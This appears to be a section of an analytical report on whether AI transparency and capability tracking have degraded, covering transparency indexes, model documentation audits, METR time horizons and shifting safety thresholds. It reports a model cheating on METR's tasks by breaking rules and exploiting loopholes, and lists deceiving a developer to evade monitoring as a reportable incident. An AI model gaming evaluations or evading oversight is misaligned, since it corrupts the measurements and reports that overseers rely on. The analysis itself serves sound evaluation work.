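No published series shows that developers have become slower to disclose incidents or disclose a smaller share of them. Manifold's ledger could support a simple test of speed, comparing disclosure delays for incidents from the second half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026, and counting only incidents that companies disclosed within 120 days. By 30 October 2026, companies had had at least that long to disclose any incident from either period. Testing whether they disclose a smaller share would be harder, because it requires an independent list of incidents. Transluce has begun to assemble one from the traces that agents leave on public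 websites, but it covers only agents that reach the open internet.

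## Evidence from developers' model documentation

Developers disclose incidents irregularly, but they usually publish some documentation with a major new model. Researchers can therefore ask the same questions about successive models and compare the answers, which incident disclosures rarely allow. The results depend heavily on which companies, questions and documents they include.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

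The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. In each edition, a company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing how much energy it used to train its flagship model. According to Wan and colleagues, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

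The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators but gathered information differently. In 2023 the index's team searched for what ten companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, through which they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this new information accounted for about half of their points. The public did learn more, but much of the rise in scores happened because the team had asked for reports, and companies could stop providing them.

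For the 2025 edition, the team approached 23 companies, up from 19, but the number that submitted reports fell from 14 to 7. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. The team researched six other companies itself with the help of an AI agent, bringing the total to 13.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those the team researched itself. Some indicators require facts that outsiders would struggle to find, such as how a company organises the staff who work on a model. Companies that write their own reports may also be more open. On six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, they averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others. Lower participation could therefore reduce the average score even if no company removed anything from its website.

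The team also rewrote the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some became stricter: a company could once earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators are now easier to meet. For several kinds of training data, a company has to disclose only the five largest sources, and it can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the figure. Wan and colleagues list the change of indicators among the possible causes of the fall but do not estimate how many points it accounts for.

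### Comparing the same companies

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
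| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give 2025 scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher scores of 46 and 31 fit the overall average they report. Using the higher scores, the size of the fall in the average depends on which companies are included.

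| Companies in the average | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| The nine in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| The six in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The nine returning companies' scores fell by 6 points on average, which accounts for about a third of the 17-point fall in the overall average. The rest came from changes in which companies were included. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025, while the five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024.

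Even a 6-point fall could happen because a company gave its staff less time to reply to its draft score, not because it became more secretive. After the team sent companies their draft scores in 2025, the companies' corrections and additions raised those scores by 9.7 points on average.

Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score barely changed because a combined 47-point gain by IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five. The median fell from 56 to 41, a large drop that the average did not show.

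The seven are also a favourable sample because they were willing to keep reporting. Mistral was not, and its score fell the most. Some of that drop may have occurred because the team had to search for the information itself, but Mistral's flagship had also changed from a model that anyone could download in 2024 to one that was not openly downloadable in 2025.

Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 result as a return to 2023 levels. But the six companies included in all three editions averaged 7 points more in 2025 than in 2023, even though some indicators were stricter. All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024.

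The index is therefore good evidence that most returning companies satisfied fewer of the current indicators than of the old ones, but weak evidence of how much less they disclosed. Someone could measure that by scoring the public reports from 2024 against the 36 reworked indicators. Scoring them against the 55 new indicators would be unfair, because nobody had asked companies those questions in 2024.

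### How the fall reached readers

The index team states near the top of the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that it updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. But the university titled its announcement of the results *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), which presents the fall as a change in the companies' behaviour.

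Help Net Security also reported that overall disclosure had declined, citing the two averages as evidence. In October 2026 the Brazilian business magazine Exame put the fall from 58 to 40 in its headline, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The article advises caution because the criteria had changed, but only towards the end.

A reader of these headlines could easily think companies had cut their disclosure by almost a third. This error is the opposite of false stability, because a change in method makes a decline look larger than it was. The 17-point fall greatly overstates the average loss among the nine returning companies, but it is close to the 14-point fall in their median, from 55 to 41.

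### Information that companies stopped giving

Changes in the index affect individual answers less than they affect averages. Wan and colleagues compared companies' 2024 and 2025 disclosures on the same subjects and found several clear losses.

In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model and instead referred readers to its suppliers' sustainability programmes. It had also stopped disclosing the size of its training data. AI21 Labs still had the third-highest score in the index, so a company can score well even after it stops disclosing information it used to disclose.

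OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named none in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and software looked for misuse and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. The card for o3, its 2025 flagship, contained much less about this. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but it published no similar list or technical report for Llama 4.

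These losses occur between one model and the next. AI21 Labs' energy figures for its old model could still be online, but they are out of date, and someone studying the new model would find none.

The scores do not always reflect how useful the information is. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained a model on 16,000 processors. In 2025 it disclosed the type of processor and the total processing time, 7.38 million hours, but not the number of processors, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial loss. Yet multiplying the hours by the processors' peak power of 700 watts gives an upper estimate of their energy use, about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, which cannot be calculated from the number of processors alone.

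A developer's answers can also become less precise without changing its score, and Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs as an example. The company had once specified 768 processors of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025 it mentioned about 1,500 processors of three types, split roughly 60 to 40 between two manufacturers.

Some companies became more explicit about what they were leaving out. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary for 27 indicators, while Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the answer for 33 and Google did the same for 30. These statements don't provide the missing information, but they let readers see that it is missing.

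### An audit with fixed indicators

*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), a later audit, avoids the change of indicators by scoring old and new models on the same set. It uses 24 indicators from the 2025 index, all related to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The audit covers 41 entries from 17 model families. Most entries are single releases, but some combine several versions that share documents. A language model scored the entries first, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents.

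Ten of the families had more than one entry, which allowed 24 comparisons between a model and its successor. The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. In total, successors lost 38 points their predecessors had earned and gained 28 new ones.

| Family | Scores in order of release, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
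| K2 | 17, 15 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |

Six families ended with a lower score than they started with, two with a higher one and two with the same. The net loss over 24 comparisons was 10 points, an average of less than half a point per comparison. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen by chance about a third of the time. The audit therefore gives only weak evidence of a general decline, although the steady fall at DeepSeek is harder to attribute to chance.

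The totals also hide changes in what developers disclose. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, unusually open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, but only 14 of those points were for the same items. The documents for OLMo 3 gained three points for describing how the developers collected web pages, what subjects the training data covered and what hardware they used. They lost three points on the amount of computing in the final training run, the supplier of that computing and the earlier models on which OLMo 3 depended.

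OLMo 3's documents are more useful for studying the subjects in the training data but less useful for estimating the resources that training used, because knowing the hardware is of limited help without the amount of computing. A chart of total scores would be flat and show neither change.

A developer's total score can also rise while it loses points on individual items. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta's score rose from 6 to 8 because it explained more about how it processed its data and what hardware it used. Over the same period, it lost points it had earned for explaining its use of customer data and the mix of languages in its training data. The first Llama report listed the sources of the training data and the share from each, but neither later report had an equivalent list.

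Islam and Zaman warn that a lost point does not prove that a developer withdrew information. They credited a new model with its predecessor's documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a new model lost the point if its developer reused the same data without saying so. They also scored every model on the documents available at the time of the audit, by which point developers had had more time to document older models. Either choice could make disclosure appear to decline when it had not.

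The way the audit selected models could hide a decline in disclosure. It normally included a model only if the developer had published a technical report, so it would exclude models from a developer that had stopped writing them. Llama 4 had no technical report, and the audit's Llama series ends at 3.1. The audit also covers only downloadable models, so it cannot show whether disclosure has changed for models that companies offer only through their own services, including the flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

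### Model cards and the documents behind them

Islam and Zaman read technical reports and official material such as model cards and code repositories. A simpler audit would cover only the model cards, since nearly every model has one in a predictable place. In their study of 26 code-writing models, Xu and colleagues tested what such an audit would miss.

The researchers found 40 large changes in disclosure between one release and the next. Reading the cards alone showed 21 of them and missed 19, while reading the cards and linked documents together showed 23. If the 40 are all the changes that either method found, as the totals suggest, only four were found by both, and the other 17 that the cards alone showed disappeared, or at least were no longer large, once the researchers also read the linked documents.

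Scores averaged 2.82 out of 5 with the linked documents and 1.77 without them. For OLMo 2, for example, a program that lists a model's components found the technical paper but recorded the energy use as missing. The paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining and emissions equivalent to about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide. None of the 26 model cards had the standard emissions field filled in, so an auditor who checked only that field would have concluded that no developer disclosed emissions.

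With the linked documents included, improvements outnumbered declines, whereas Islam and Zaman found more falls than rises. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues counted only large changes on single aspects of ethical sourcing in models that can write code, while Islam and Zaman compared total scores on pretraining across a wider range of language models. Developers may be writing more about energy and privacy but less about their data sources and computing power, so neither study supports a general claim that documentation is improving or getting worse.

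### Whether the documents describe the model in use

A system card can become less accurate without being edited. Suppose a card reports that a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer later loosens a filter that screens the requests, and the refusal rate falls to 85 per cent. The model's name and the figure on the card stay the same, so a reader would see no sign of the change.

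*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could detect silent updates from public information. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves, without a public disclosure that ties the change to a named version and date. The developer might retrain the model or change the software around it, such as the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation.

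The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about practices such as naming versions, recording changes and linking safety tests to particular versions. The nine companies assessed, all of which offer their own models through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8, although access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, which may have affected its score.

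| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 |
| Publishes safety test results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety between successive versions | 6 |
| Publishes a list showing which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested, in a form that customers can request | 1 (in part) |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one it tested | 0 |

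The low scores are not mainly due to developers publishing nothing about safety. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is 40 pages long and contains detailed test results, but it refers to the tested models by general names such as "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can request a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not state whether the results came from that version.

Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It uses fixed identifiers and states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. However, some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also cannot check whether the model answering them is the one named.

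DeepSeek's release notes record ten releases of the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, during which the name stayed the same. Anyone who read the notes could see that the model had changed. But a customer who kept requesting "deepseek-chat" and relied on an early evaluation could have been using a model to which that evaluation no longer applied.

It is technically possible to identify models more precisely. Replicate, a company that hosts models for other developers, labels each one with a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator can record the code and later check whether the model has changed. Developers that offer their models only through their own services could find this harder, because they also change filters and instructions and may want to keep those secret. But they could publish the date of each change without revealing what changed.

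Outsiders could also look for changes by running the same tests every month. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service at six of the nine companies either restrict such testing or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it. Cohere scored well on the Scorecard but explicitly bans use of its service for benchmarking. The other five have more general clauses that they might never enforce against an academic researcher, but the legal risk might still deter researchers from testing.

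The Scorecard measures whether readers could notice a change, not how often developers make changes in secret. One researcher assigned the scores, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not score the companies independently. The scores describe a single point in time, so they cannot show that the public record has become less complete.

### When the documents appear

A system card published three months after a model's release cannot help people who decide on the first day whether to use the model. None of these scoring exercises reports the number of days between each release and its system card, so they cannot show whether documentation is getting later. A late document would score the same as a prompt one in the fixed-indicator audit.

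Two of the Transparency Index's indicators test promptness in a limited way, by requiring a company to evaluate its model before release and publish the results at the same time as the model. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, but only 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published those results with the model. The other nine did not necessarily publish late, since a company that never published its risk results would also fail the indicator.

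To measure the delay, an analyst would also have to decide when a model counts as released. Google says it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outsiders, then to a small share of its users, and finally to everyone. A card published on the last of these dates has no delay if release means availability to everyone, but could be several weeks late if release means an earlier stage. An analyst who used the first date for one year's models and the last date for the next year's would see the delay shrink even if cards were not being published any sooner.

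Documents that developers are supposed to update are easier to monitor. In May 2025 OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for its models' safety test results. It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept the hub up to date, but anyone can check by comparing the models listed there with those that OpenAI currently offers. Twenty organisations submitted the first reports under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries set up for AI developers. It is also unclear whether these organisations have reported again, which anyone can check by looking for a later report from each. The total number of reports would be a poor measure of this, because it could stay the same if new participants replaced those that had stopped.

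The Transparency Index is also a voluntary report that can become outdated. Its first two editions came out seven months apart, and the third followed 19 months later. In October 2026, Exame still treated the 2025 edition as the latest. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026. A reader could mistake it for a new edition, but its scores are the same as those in the 2025 edition. They describe the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, and every frontier company in the index has since replaced its model.

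The next edition may be hard to compare with this one even if the indicators stay the same. European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores. If companies gained five points from these summaries and lost five by dropping information they had volunteered, their totals would not change. An analyst could separate the gain from the loss by scoring the legally required information on its own.

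## Evidence from capability trackers and safety thresholds

Capability trackers also have to change their tests, mainly because nearly every new model eventually passes them. The scores then no longer show which models are more capable, so the organisation running the tracker adds harder tasks, which can create a break in series.

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known capability measure of this kind. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it measures difficulty by the average time of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long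 the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Revisions to the time horizon in 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, moved to different testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. According to its January 2026 post, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The figures for the most capable models therefore depended most on the tasks whose human times were least certain.

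Changing the tasks moved some scores considerably. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones, an increase of 56 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Anyone comparing GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new one would conclude that the horizon had grown 2.3-fold, when the growth on the new tasks alone was 1.5-fold. This mistake was easy to make because a copy of METR's tracker from August 2026 still gave GPT-5's old score in its FAQ.

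On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical adjustment that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less, according to METR's March 2026 post. A model with a measured horizon of 300 minutes just after the correction could therefore look worse than one measured at 320 minutes just before it, even if it was better. The correction would also have slightly flattened the recent trend.

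METR announced both changes and listed the correction in the tracker's update log, but people who had saved an old figure or chart would still have had to check the log. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the measure's main developers had already complained that many people overstate its precision.

Two later studies tested how much METR's results depend on its method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend can therefore be right even if the horizons are wrong. One untested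 possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the trend as well.

The units of time horizon may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that difficulty rises steadily with task length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would appear to speed up as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down, even if they improved at a constant rate.

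### A ceiling and a model that cheated

METR reported in its February 2026 progress report that even the expanded task set was nearly too easy for the best models. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Because 16 hours is the limit of the test, later gains could go unrecorded. If the next three models had horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours and METR recorded each as "at least 16", a chart would show a flat line while the horizon quadrupled.

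In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three results. The model cheated (broke a task's rules or exploited a loophole) more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours |

R&D World reported that the uncertainty range around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and below Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure might think progress had stalled. METR's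 usual rule makes sense for a model that rarely cheats, but as cheating becomes more common, the rule can lower the scores of models whose abilities are growing.

METR published the three figures in a separate report and did not add Sol to the tracker. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's reasoning before release. METR is an independent tester, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published.

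### What the gap in the tracker meant

In mid-August 2026 the tracker's latest entry was still Mythos, from 8 May. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. It said that its capacity is limited, that a test takes at least one or two weeks and often longer to publish, and that nobody should treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

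Charts that reuse the data do not always include this warning. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots the longest horizon METR has measured so far. This line cannot fall, and it stays level whenever METR adds nothing. At the start of September, the chart's latest observation was from April, although the page listed new data as expected monthly. A visitor who compared that date with the schedule could see that the data were late, but the line alone would look the same during a real plateau.

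METR's updated chart, released on 20 November with much longer tasks, showed that there had been no plateau. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it, which is hardest for models that finish its longest tasks or cheat frequently, so the missing models were not a random sample. Its tracker is most likely to omit the models that would change the trend.

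The November figure is also not directly comparable with the one from May. The May figure of 16 hours is a minimum, and METR changed the tasks between the two, so the 2.5-fold difference between 16 hours and a 40-hour week is not a reliable measure of growth. An analyst would need scores for both models on the new tasks to measure it.

METR also tried tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests for AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and another in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR combined such tasks with coding tasks in one figure, the time horizon could drop because the mix of tasks had changed. METR's update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities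 are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Some readers estimate the time horizons of models METR has not tested from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Among the models METR has measured, a score about five points higher went with a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such estimates with data from inside Google and OpenAI. On real work, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and impossible requests. The estimates based on the ECI were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

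Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the work, while an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to treat a horizon estimated from the index as a measurement of real work, but it does not show that METR's measurements are wrong. Among the company data, OpenAI's series changed method between its September and November 2026 releases, so the November figures should replace the earlier ones, not extend them.

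### Models that outsiders never see

Public trackers test released models, but developers also have better ones that they have not released. Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, including three whose training had finished since July.

METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's internal version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone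 who read the two figures in order could mistake the difference for a further acceleration.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that an analyst looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, rather than an acceleration. He argues that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included. If METR's data are right, the public series looked steadier than the progress inside the company because it left out some models. This is the closest thing to false stability in the capability record, though nobody had claimed that the public series was complete.

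METR's result warrants caution. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Readers also cannot examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most useful. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. Anthropic also decides whether METR can return, so there may never be a second measurement to compare with the first.

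### Corrected tests and rescaled indexes

Errors in a test can also create a ceiling. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The new version dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A wrong entry in the answer key causes a correct solution to be marked as a failure. If 20 of 100 answers in the key were wrong, a model that solved every problem would score 80 per cent. More capable models after it would get the same score, so the errors in the key would make the trend line flat.

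The best score on the hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025, on the original problems, and 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on the corrected ones. At most 42 per cent of the problems were corrected, so the corrections cannot explain most of the rise, but the 92.6-point difference is not an exact measure of improvement. Rerunning the older model on the corrected problems would give a score that can be compared directly. Epoch labelled the new version, so readers can at least tell which scores come from the same set of problems.

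Joining scores from different versions is more misleading when an index changes its component tests. In January 2026, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, replaced those that had become too easy, and the leading score fell from 73 to about 50. A chart that joined these scores would show the best AI models losing almost a third of their ability overnight. By September the index had reached version 4.3. A 23-point drop is easy to notice, but a smaller revision that cancelled out a few months of progress would leave a flat line, and readers would have no obvious reason to check the version number.

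ECI scores can change without a new version number because Epoch fits all models' scores together, so new test results can move old scores. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. A later page, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166. One point is about a month of progress at the recent rate, but someone comparing two models with close scores should take both scores from the same day.

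### Training compute that nobody publishes

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Developers have made models more capable partly by using more of it, so researchers follow it as a rough guide to where capabilities are heading. Epoch AI collects published figures and estimates the others. For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

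Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ calculations. OpenAI's own figure, published in 2020, was 3.14 × 10²³.

Nobody could repeat this exercise for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI omitted the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. Anyone who wants a figure has to infer it from indirect evidence, such as a developer's hardware or leaked details. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that compute was still among the topics companies were most secretive about.

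Suppose that in one year every leading developer publishes the compute its models used, and the largest model used 100 units. Three years later, the largest closed model uses 900 units, but only the developers of downloadable models still publish, and their largest model used 150. A chart of the published figures would show growth of 50 per cent, when compute had actually grown ninefold. The share of leading models with a reliable estimate each year would be the warning sign, so it belongs next to the trend line. Without it, a reader cannot distinguish slower growth from a change in who publishes.

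The missing training compute figures already affect an argument about Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Both could be right, since a company can spend money on experiments, data and staff besides training compute. If the compute figures were published, outsiders could test METR's claim.

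### When "threshold not reached" changes its meaning

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a safety policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to speed up AI research. If a developer changes how it defines a threshold, its later announcements that models are below that threshold may not be comparable with earlier ones, just as entries in an incident database may not be comparable after a change in definition.

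| Policy | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Dramatic acceleration": two average years of progress in one, compared with 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, after February 2026 | Two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI, December 2023, High | The model does new, open-ended machine-learning work that is a major step towards improving itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would |
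| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | The model outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time to a new generation of models to a fifth |

Anthropic's 2025 policy measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²). The policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic.

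The 2025 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked the safeguards that a threshold required. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic now plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. The threshold itself sounds much the same, but "not reached" now means that the deadline for these plans has not arrived, whereas it used to mean that no duty to pause had arisen.

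Whether a threshold counts as crossed can also depend on the choice of baseline. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In November METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, read their report and Anthropic's policy as implying that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement may still have been correct in August, since METR's estimate was for October.

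METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the 2025 policy used 2018 to 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, rose by only 10 a year during METR's baseline period, and now rises by 20. Progress is now twice as fast as in METR's baseline period but only a third faster than normal. Two analysts who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether the threshold has been reached.

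OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for "model autonomy". In April, OpenAI removed the two lower levels and replaced the category with "AI self-improvement". The next day it reported that o3, a more capable model, had not reached High. This did not show that safety had improved, since Medium was also below High, but readers comparing the two results could think it had. Readers also lost an early warning because they could no longer see a model move from Low to Medium. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on severe risks that it could measure, and it moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help to a list of topics for further research.

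The two companies' statements also aren't equivalent, because Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the whole company progresses, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps each researcher. A model that gave every researcher a good assistant could reach OpenAI's High threshold without coming near Anthropic's if a shortage of computing power held back the company's overall progress. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would be at Anthropic's threshold but far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

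In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not. OpenAI called Astra the first such model it was deploying externally, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier, so the announcement may not show when OpenAI first had such a model.

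## What keeps a reporting system from degrading

A developer that stops voluntary reporting breaks no rule, so an obvious safeguard is a legal duty to report. By December 2026 several governments had adopted such a duty for AI, but these laws apply to few developers and few kinds of incident. A duty to report also does little about slow detection, changing definitions or readers who misunderstand the figures, which need separate safeguards.

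### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
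- A catastrophic risk leads to harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

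New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses much the same categories. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to those in the other two states, with independent compliance audits added, but gives no reporting deadline.

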